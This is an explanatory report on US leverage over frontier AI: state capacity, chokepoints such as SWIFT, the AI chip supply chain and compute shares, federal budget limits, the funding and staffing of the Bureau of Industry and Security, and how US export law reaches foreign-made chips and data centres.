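# How far US state power reaches in governing frontier technology: budget, allies, military and intelligence

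## State capacity, leverage and the supply chain of frontier AI

The United States governs frontier technology partly by regulating its own companies and partly by trying to shape what foreign governments and firms can build. In 2026 the foreign effort centres on artificial intelligence (AI) and the advanced chips that supply its compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The US government restricts exports, imposes sanctions, gathers intelligence, bargains with allies and rivals, and can threaten or use armed force. It can draw on the world's largest national budget, a wide network of allies, a military with global reach and a very large intelligence apparatus. Earlier administrations used similar tools against Soviet imports of Western machinery and other countries' nuclear weapons programmes, with uneven results. It is hard to say how much of a foreign AI programme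 the US can reach with these resources.

### Capacity and size

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through money, staff, information, law and force. The idea owes much to the sociologist Michael Mann, whose *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power, because most of their subjects were out of reach. A modern tax office has far less despotic power, but it can collect tax from nearly everyone's wages before they are paid.

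Mann classed the capitalist democracies as despotically weak and infrastructurally strong. They have great power over individuals but little over dominant groups, including business. This weakness need not limit them much. Mann judged that Britain mobilised its society for the Second World War more fully than either Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did.

The distinction matters in practice for AI because private companies design the chips, own most of the data centres and train the models. A state like the United States reaches the technology through those companies, by licence, subpoena and contract, and has to bargain with them. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), which applies Mann's concepts to the United States, describes infrastructural power as reciprocal between firms and the state, and warns that in wartime it can be used for despotic ends. Mann's definition also covers only power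 within a state's own territory, so a government can have a great deal of infrastructural power and still have no hold over a company in Shenzhen.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley objects to measuring power by gross indicators such as population and gross domestic product (GDP). He proposes measuring net resources, which are a country's assets minus its liabilities, including the cost of feeding, policing and defending its own people. His rough proxy is GDP multiplied by GDP per head. If two states each produce $20 trillion a year, but one has 330 million people and the other has 1.4 billion, they tie on gross output. The first scores about four times higher on Beckley's proxy because the second must support about four times as many people from the same output.

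The proxy is crude, and it leaves out what form the surplus takes. A state can have a large surplus and still employ very few people who know how to trace a chip shipment. In the US, that job belongs largely to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces controls on exports with both civilian and military uses.

### From resource to changed conduct

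Capacity is what a government can do, while leverage is the ability to change another actor's conduct by granting, withholding or threatening something that actor values. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) adopts a similar test from the political scientist Joseph Nye, who ties power to getting the outcome one wants. The article gives the example of nuclear weapons, which are incomparably destructive but of limited use beyond deterring other nuclear powers.

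A state can do four things to a foreign technology programme: deny it inputs, detect its activity, offer it inducements or compel it by force. For any of these to work, the state needs a resource and an instrument (a law, an agency or a military unit) that can apply the resource to a particular target, and the target must change what it does as a result.

| Action | Resource | Instrument | Where the chain tends to break |
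|---|---|---|---|
| Deny inputs | Control of goods, software or finance that the programme needs | Export licences, sanctions | Another country's supplier sells the same thing (backfill), or smugglers do |
| Detect activity | Satellites, intercepted signals, company records | Intelligence agencies, subpoenas, inspections | The programme looks like ordinary commerce |
| Offer inducements | Money, technology, market access, military protection | Treaties, loans, export permissions | The target prizes the programme more, or doubts the promise |
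| Compel by force | Armed forces, cyber units | Strikes, seizures, sabotage, threats | The target rebuilds or retaliates |

An inducement works only if the target accepts it. Denial and force can succeed against an unwilling target, because a laboratory without chips cannot train a large model whatever its government wants. They can also fail if the target endures the harm and carries on. Detection changes little by itself, but the other three depend on it, because officials cannot block a shipment to a front company they have never heard of, or pay for a shutdown they cannot confirm.

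### Weaponized interdependence

The force of denial depends partly on market size, since losing a big supplier or customer hurts more than losing a small one. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) adds that it also depends on the shape of the network through which trade runs. A network consists of nodes (banks, servers, factories) and the ties between them. In many economic networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Newcomers prefer to connect where others already connect, because a payment system that every bank uses is more useful to each bank than one that a dozen use. Once this pattern has set, leaving is hard unless everybody leaves together.

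The older liberal account, which Nye developed with Robert Keohane, held that interdependence makes both sides vulnerable and that lopsided networks even out over time. Farrell and Newman argue that key networks have become more lopsided, and that the state with authority over a hub gains two advantages. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it. A chokepoint, in a supply chain as in a network, is a step that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. The panopticon effect is the ability to read what passes through the hub, including business between two foreign parties. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could watch all the rest.

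To use a hub as leverage, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions able to use that jurisdiction. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. The second condition is close to Mann's infrastructural power, but his definition doesn't explain how that power reaches across borders. A government that can give orders to a firm at home can also reach the foreigners who cannot do without that firm.

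Their first case is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body asked to see its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the data by subpoena. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist finance.

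SWIFT became a chokepoint for Iran in 2012. In February, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March, the European Union banned messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Restoring access became a priority for Iran's negotiators and a key part of the 2015 nuclear agreement. The disconnection's contribution to the agreement is difficult to isolate because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012.

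Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU or the United States could easily have done this alone, because the EU lacked suitable institutions and the United States would have faced a fight over a hub located in Europe. Events in 2018 complicate that judgement. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT again. The EU objected, but SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions, citing the stability of the financial system. American pressure prevailed over allied opposition, at least in the short run. It also led Germany's foreign minister to discuss European payment channels less exposed to the United States.

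The United States used its central position in the internet for surveillance (the panopticon effect) but not to cut others off (the chokepoint effect). About 300 cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. Under the PRISM programme, the government compelled technology companies to produce records on foreigners, while the National Security Agency copied traffic in bulk with help from telecommunications firms such as AT&T. This surveillance did not require allied consent and continued despite allied objections. Successive administrations did not use the same position to deny access because they believed that an open internet served American interests, had committed to leaving online business largely unregulated, and had few legal means of making these firms shut anyone out. American dominance was arguably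 greater online than in finance, so the contrast between the two is good evidence that institutions affect how a state uses its power, separately from its control of the hub.

Farrell and Newman examine only two cases and call the exercise a plausibility probe. They say the theory does not apply to oil, which has too many sellers for any single point of control. Targets also try to reduce their dependence. After the United States barred the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman think the defection of European allies would do more damage than evasion by Russia or China, because the Europeans control some hubs and could build others. The United States does not hold every chokepoint either, since China controls rare earths.

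### Who holds each step of the AI supply chain

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A foundry then makes the processor in silicon, using lithography machines that project the circuit pattern with light. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and packaging plants join the memory to the processor. The finished chips go into data centres, where developers train and run their models.

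| Step | Main holders | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Direct authority over all but Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned, with large US operations) | Direct authority over the main suppliers |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced machines; Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types | Needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or a legal hold through American components |
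| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), far ahead of Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) and SMIC (China) | Needs Taiwanese cooperation, or a legal hold through American tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Direct authority over Micron only |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US); Alibaba, Huawei and others (China) | Direct authority over the American owners |
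| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta (US); DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (China) | Direct authority over the American developers |

The chip industry resembles SWIFT more than the internet. American firms dominate both ends of the supply chain, but the middle runs through allies and partners. The narrowest point is Taiwan, where one foundry makes most of the chips inside AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States can therefore impose some measures unilaterally, but others work only if partner governments adopt or enforce them too.

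Chips also differ from payment messages in ways that weaken both effects. Cutting a bank off from SWIFT takes effect immediately, but chips already delivered keep working for years, so denying a rival new chips slows the growth of its compute without reducing its existing stock. A chip in a warehouse also generates no message through a hub that American officials can read.

By contrast, *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production has become a binding constraint on building AI computing capacity and concludes that this scarcity gives the United States more leverage. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, also describes a strained supply chain and tracks advanced processor manufacturing, memory and packaging. The conclusion about leverage seems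 sound for now, because a buyer who loses access to American chips will struggle to find others, while the seller has other customers waiting. That leverage may weaken as new factories are built, though this takes years, and the shortage gives China an added reason to build its own.

### American and Chinese shares of compute

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, which express every AI chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million, and that Nvidia chips account for over 60 percent of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the latest estimate of where the compute is. It reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

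Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* has a lower figure for China. It finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but this excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, roughly a third of the country's compute. This would imply a Chinese total near two million, or about 12 percent of Stanford HAI's world count, which is close to the 10 percent figure. However, the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound. The size of the Chinese stock is therefore known only roughly, though the American lead is well beyond these margins.

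China's domestic chip production has done little so far to close the gap with the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the proportion could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Two of the three main memory makers are based in South Korea, so any American attempt to maintain the gap would depend heavily on that country.

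Ownership within the American share is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These five companies, all subject to US law, are the closest thing AI has to a hub. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so a country's share of chips is only a loose guide to its share of advanced models. The United States and China together account for nearly all the estimated training compute in a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database of notable models, though the chart omits models with no compute estimate.

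The location of chips is an imperfect guide to who uses them. Chinese customers can rent chips in data centres outside China. Epoch AI notes that current US export controls generally permit this, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. No estimate of the compute China holds includes these rented chips.

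## What the federal budget can buy, and the small offices that spend it

The US government spent $7.40 trillion and took in $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended on 30 September, according to the Treasury figures in Reuters' *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (2026). The deficit was $1.99 trillion, so the government borrowed about 27 cents of every dollar it spent. Officials can direct very little of this money to chips, AI or export enforcement at short notice, because earlier laws have already committed most of it and Congress has to vote on the rest.

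### How much of the money can move

Standing laws set who qualifies for mandatory spending and how much they get, so Congress does not vote on it each year. In fiscal 2026, Social Security, the public pension, cost nearly $1.7 trillion, and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, cost nearly $1.1 trillion (UA.News, *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*, 2026, citing CNBC). Net interest on the debt cost more than $1 trillion. Together, these three items made up about half of all outlays. To free that money, Congress would have to cut pensions and medical cover for tens of millions of voters, or default on the government's bonds.

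Discretionary spending is the part of the federal budget that Congress sets every year, in twelve appropriations bills. It has made up roughly a quarter of the total in recent years, and about half of it goes to defence. Salaries, rents and existing contracts take up much of the rest. Each appropriation is for a stated purpose, and an agency can shift money between purposes only within limits that Congress sets. A president who decided midyear that the country needed more chip inspectors could not pay for them with money appropriated for the national parks.

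New appropriations also tend to arrive late. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 with none of the twelve appropriations bills in force. By late November the House had passed three and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Meanwhile, the government runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds most agencies near the previous year's funding. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that a stopgap generally rules out new programmes unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly. The current resolution expires on 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has drawn up exceptions for a further stopgap, to 31 March. They include more than $20 billion for submarines, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile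 shield and $2 billion for NASA's return to the Moon.

Congress can act faster through a supplemental, a spending law outside the annual bills. During the Covid-19 pandemic it approved trillions of dollars through supplementals and other relief laws, and the deficit reached $2.77 trillion in fiscal 2021. The United States can evidently spend very large sums in an emergency, but most lawmakers first have to agree that the emergency exists. After technical failures halted flights nationwide in November 2026, the transportation secretary asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, reported that both parties were sceptical and that key members demanded an explanation of the failure first.

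The administration is also seeking $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The House Appropriations Committee, which the president's party controls, called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

The Treasury can sell bonds within days, but officials cannot spend the proceeds unless a law permits it. Debt service, before subtracting the government's own interest income, rose 12 percent in fiscal 2026 to a record $1.36 trillion. A president also cannot easily raise money alone. Donald Trump imposed broad tariffs in 2025 under emergency powers, but the Supreme Court struck down a large part of them in February 2026, and the Treasury paid back $145 billion over the year.

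### Outbidding, subsidising or buying into the industry

The federal government has bought frontier technology before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion between 1960 and 1973. Each took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year. In those years, the Manhattan Project took around 1 percent of federal spending, compared with a little over 2 percent for Apollo, because the wartime budget was so large relative to GDP.

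The Treasury put the fiscal 2026 deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. An effort on the same scale today would therefore cost about $130 billion a year. The government could afford this, since it is less than 2 percent of current federal spending. But it would be a large political request, about five times the $24.9 billion that the Senate's draft bill provides for all of NASA, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

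Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned several hundred billion dollars of combined capital spending for 2026, most of it on data centres and their equipment. A federal programme on the scale of Apollo would add to that total but not far exceed it. The government would be one large buyer among several in AI, whereas it was the only customer for the atomic bomb. If chip production is the binding constraint, as CNAS argues, more federal spending would mostly divert chips from private buyers and raise prices, and the country would gain little compute until new factories open.

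The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives Washington a cheaper way to get priority, by letting the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. But neither spending nor priority at home has much effect on a laboratory in China, because an American purchase reduces a foreign programme's compute only if the chips would otherwise have gone there.

Subsidies can have a more lasting effect by moving a step of the supply chain onto American soil. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. Companies paid most of the cost of the factories. TSMC, for instance, was awarded up to $6.6 billion towards plants in Arizona on which it had planned to spend more than $65 billion. If a foundry moves its most advanced production from Taiwan to Arizona, the United States gains direct jurisdiction over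 a step it now reaches through a partner. The move takes years, and the newest processes have so far stayed in Taiwan.

A second subsidy, the Section 48D tax credit, returns part of the cost of a chip factory to the company that builds it. The rate was initially 25 percent and is now 35 percent. The credit needs no annual appropriation and has no overall cap, so its cost rises with construction, but a project must break ground by the end of 2026 to qualify. The Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026) lists an extension among the tax measures that might pass with the year-end funding bill, but companies deciding on ten-year investments can't be sure it will.

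The government has also begun to take shares in companies. In August 2025 it acquired about a tenth of Intel, paying with $8.9 billion of federal awards that the company had not yet received. The deal needed no new vote in Congress, but it gave the government little control, because it came with no board seat and officials agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A tenth of a top AI company worth $3 trillion would cost $300 billion, or about a third of the $917 billion that the government spent on defence in fiscal 2026. The government can already stop such a company from selling abroad by requiring a licence, which costs almost nothing to impose. Ownership would also give the Treasury a financial interest in sales that export officials might want to forbid.

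The same appropriation can fund more in loans than in grants or share purchases, because Congress appropriates only the expected loss on a loan. The US International Development Finance Corporation lends to, insures and invests in private projects abroad, and in December 2025 Congress raised the ceiling on its commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods, up to a ceiling of $135 billion. Either agency could make a data centre full of Nvidia chips cheaper for a foreign government than one built by Huawei. This inducement is limited because a borrower can buy from both suppliers, and the lender has less leverage once it has paid out the money.

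### Three cents in every thousand dollars

Denying chips to a foreign programme takes far less money than any of this, but it requires officials who can read a licence application, visit a warehouse and build a criminal case. BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. That is about 3 cents of every $1,000 the federal government spends. BIS depends for many of its leads on the intelligence agencies, whose budget is hundreds of times larger.

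BIS spends only part of the 3 cents on controlling exports, because it also investigates whether imports threaten national security and might warrant tariffs under Section 232, and runs a programme to keep Chinese and Russian technology out of American cars. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

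The administration's 2027 budget request would greatly expand the enforcement unit, to $301 million and 669 positions, and raise the number of officials overseas to 65. Congress has moved towards the request, but no increase has yet become law.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | – | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
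| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million (draft) | None; stopgap near the 2026 level |

For 2026, the House committee backed the full 59 percent increase requested for BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Three days later, the Senate committee approved an increase of about 10 percent, according to the same service's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS ultimately received a 23 percent increase.

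For 2027 the two chambers are much closer. The House committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill gives BIS the full $450 million, according to the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill of 12 November (2026) provides $414,189,000, of which BIS could carry $94 million forward without a time limit. Even the lower figure is 76 percent above the 2026 level, so a large increase looks likely once Congress passes a full-year bill. However, Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may change these amounts, and a full-year stopgap would keep BIS at roughly its current funding level.

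Even after Congress appropriates money, an agency may not receive it. In March 2025 OMB withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had approved for BIS, 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee jointly challenged OMB's authority to release only part of the emergency money in the law. Two months later the administration asked Congress for the 59 percent increase.

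### Whether money is what BIS lacks

The best evidence on BIS's staffing is *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a 52 percent increase after inflation, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to the office that looks for foreign threats in American technology supply chains, rather than to export controls.

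The unit that reviews export licences appears to be short of staff. It had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, but the number of applications it processed each year rose by 53 percent over the decade to 2023, from 24,782 to 37,943. That is an increase from about 114 applications per position to 174. Each application may also have become harder to review, because a reviewer now has to judge whether a distributor in a third country is a front for a Chinese buyer.

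But GAO also found that BIS could not say how many people it needed. The bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, to guide budgets from 2018 to 2022. The bureau's budget requests stopped mentioning it after 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had left by the time GAO asked about it. BIS wrote another assessment in March 2024 that cited a staffing model, but the material it gave GAO did not include the model. Officials said they planned one year at a time because budgets were unpredictable, which is partly reasonable given how Congress and OMB have treated them. But planning this way also means that nobody outside the bureau can check whether 669 enforcement positions is the right number or only half of what the bureau needs.

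About 9 percent of the bureau's funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and it has lost experienced people since. *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, 2026), an NPR report, quotes Kate Koren describing "massive turnover." Koren left BIS in January 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. New funding would help refill these posts, but expertise, such as knowing which Hong Kong traders have changed their names, takes longer to replace.

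Some of the bureau's problems stem from poor information sharing and have little to do with headcount. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review licence applications, and each can object, but GAO found that they often could not see the information BIS held. BIS handles applications on an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified one. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third site, which only a few outside officials can access. Reviewers at the Department of Energy did not always know when such a report existed. Some officials had recommended denying an application only to trigger a dispute procedure that required BIS to share its information.

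Defense officials also said BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on from seven licences. BIS admitted doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Repairing the computer systems would cost a little money, and BIS asked for $3.5 million in 2025 to begin. The departments could agree on who may change a licence without any extra funding.

The licensing backlog is the clearest case in which more money might not help. BIS policy is to decide on applications within 90 days, but Sean Stein, who heads the US-China Business Council, told NPR that some had waited more than a year. In an August survey of 31 American firms that sell to China, 95 percent reported delays, and Stein put the lost business in the billions of dollars. The sample is small, and the council has an interest in the complaint because its members want to sell. One current and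 two former BIS employees, all speaking anonymously, attributed the delays to Kessler, who they said was personally screening every licence application for fear of a wrong decision. The current employee could find no pattern in what Kessler was looking for.

Koren attributes the delays to policy. The administration first allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, then rolled back some of its stricter controls after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. It still presented technology protection as a priority. Officials who do not know whether to put protecting technology or easing controls first have good reason to wait. Hiring more reviewers would not solve this, because more files would go to the same officials for a decision.

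A stalled licence keeps the goods at home while the delay lasts, but it holds up harmless products along with dangerous ones. Stein's members say that Chinese competitors often win the sale. When they do, the export control increases the revenue of the firms it is meant to slow.

The 2027 request does little about any of this. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that the largest item, $151.9 million, would pay for 290 new special agents and the additional officers overseas, while nothing in the request addresses the backlog. Kessler did ask for 38 engineers and technical experts for the licensing side, but mainly to support enforcement cases. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) similarly describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Engaging less with industry sacrifices a lot if companies' own compliance staff catch suspicious orders before any federal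 agent could.

### What the enforcement money buys

The case for more money is stronger overseas. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as the buyer promised. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. Officers posted at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of them, which would be roughly 65 visits a year for each of 25 officers. With 65 officers, BIS could do more than twice as many checks where host governments allow them. This spending can affect foreign buyers directly. If an officer finds that servers are missing, BIS can put the buyer on the Entity List, which bars it from receiving controlled goods without a licence.

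Kessler preferred to stress penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Of that total, administrative penalties, which BIS imposes itself, rose from about $10 million to $108 million. Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which also depend on prosecutors and courts, rose from about $6 million to $216 million.

A single case accounts for most of the administrative increase. In July 2025 BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on the design-software supplier Cadence for exports to Chinese organisations on the Entity List that BIS linked to nuclear weapons work. Without that penalty, the year's administrative penalties would have been about $13 million, barely above the 2024 level. One case again made up most of the total in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties, of which $252 million came from a settlement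 with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment.

A fine of this size may well persuade other companies to check their customers more carefully. Kessler said many firms had previously treated violations as a cost of doing business. But the penalty totals depend heavily on one or two settlements, so they are a poor measure of what the bureau can do in an ordinary year. Most of the money also comes from companies with offices and bank accounts in the United States, where the government's infrastructural power is greatest. A shell company in Southeast Asia that resells servers to China can close before the bureau fines it.

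This weakens the administration's financial argument for the increase. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, returning between 3 and 10 times their annual cost (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). The 2025 penalties were about 2.7 times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget, but the 2024 penalties would have covered only 13 percent of it. An office that had to fund itself through fines would also do better to pursue large American exporters than smugglers, whatever the effect on China's supply of chips. More agents are probably worth having even if fines don't cover their cost. The indictment that Kessler cited, of three people accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia, matters more for Chinese compute than a settlement over old shipments.

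BIS's duties are growing faster than its budget. On 16 November 2026, while still on stopgap funding, the bureau issued new controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule adds foreign computing services to the work of an enforcement unit that, by Kessler's account, already had more cases and leads than it could handle.

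## Acting alone: US export law applied to goods and data centres abroad

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia may need the US government's permission to keep renting computing power to a Chinese company, even if no American firm owns the building and the chips came directly from Taiwan. The United States could impose this requirement without Malaysia's or Taiwan's consent because US export law applies to certain goods wherever they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore regulate a foreign business through the American technology in its equipment.

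### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover everything inside the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item comes under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to a country such as Iran. The rule misses most chips from TSMC because the American contribution is mainly design work and factory machinery, neither of which counts as a part inside the chip.

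The foreign direct product rule extends the Export Administration Regulations to goods that a foreign company makes directly from American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Every foundry that makes advanced processors uses American machines at some stage, so the rule could in principle cover everything these foundries make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits it by writing separate versions for particular products, destinations or buyers. The version for advanced computing chips applies worldwide (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

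Suppose a Malaysian company orders a server built around Nvidia's H100. TSMC makes the processor with American machines, so the chip is subject to the EAR, and it remains so after a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into a server, according to the National Law Review (2026). The seller must then determine whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with high performance per unit of area, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

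The sale now needs a licence or not depending on the destination, the buyer and the use. Exports of such chips to about 45 countries need one, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). So do sales anywhere to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, and sales to organisations on the Entity List. For some listed organisations, BIS adds a footnote that triggers another version of the foreign direct product rule, and a foundry then needs a licence to send them chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains how this applies to 13 Chinese chip developers and subsidiaries.

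Foreign firms comply mostly because they have a lot to lose, though shell companies have much less. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also issue a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply a company with goods under the EAR. ZTE stopped its main operations within about a month of such an order in 2018. TSMC couldn't run its newest factories for long without American parts and servicing, and its biggest customers are American.

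Financial sanctions rely instead on companies' need for access to dollars. Most international payments in dollars pass through banks with accounts in New York, so the Treasury can block a listed company's payments and threaten foreign banks with the loss of their American accounts if they serve it. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The Treasury's restrictions extend automatically to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS adopted a similar test for the Entity List in September 2025, but suspended it for a year after trade negotiations with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Full financial sanctions stop all of a company's dollar business at once, which makes them hard to aim at one type of chip. They would also hurt the Western suppliers and lenders of any Chinese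 company big enough to train advanced models.

### From Huawei to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC kept making Huawei's processors, because they were foreign-made and contained too little American content to cross the de minimis threshold. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover chips Huawei designed, and in August it extended the rule to nearly any chip Huawei might buy. TSMC stopped shipping in mid-September. Huawei's consumer revenue fell by almost half in 2021, though it had also sold its budget phone brand.

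The effect partly faded. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC, China's leading foundry, had made on a 7-nanometre process, about two generations behind TSMC. In 2024 analysts took apart Huawei's AI processors and found TSMC silicon that had reached Huawei through another chip designer. The foreign direct product rule applied to TSMC, but TSMC did not know that its customer was working for Huawei.

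In October 2022 BIS widened its controls, restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and barring Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, the measures were new in that the United States acted alone, against one country, and on essentially commercial goods several stages away from a weapon. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said weeks earlier that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

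Nvidia responded with chips for China that fell just under the limits. The 2022 rule partly depended on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), slower connections no longer exempted a chip, and Nvidia designed the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington required a licence for them in April 2025.

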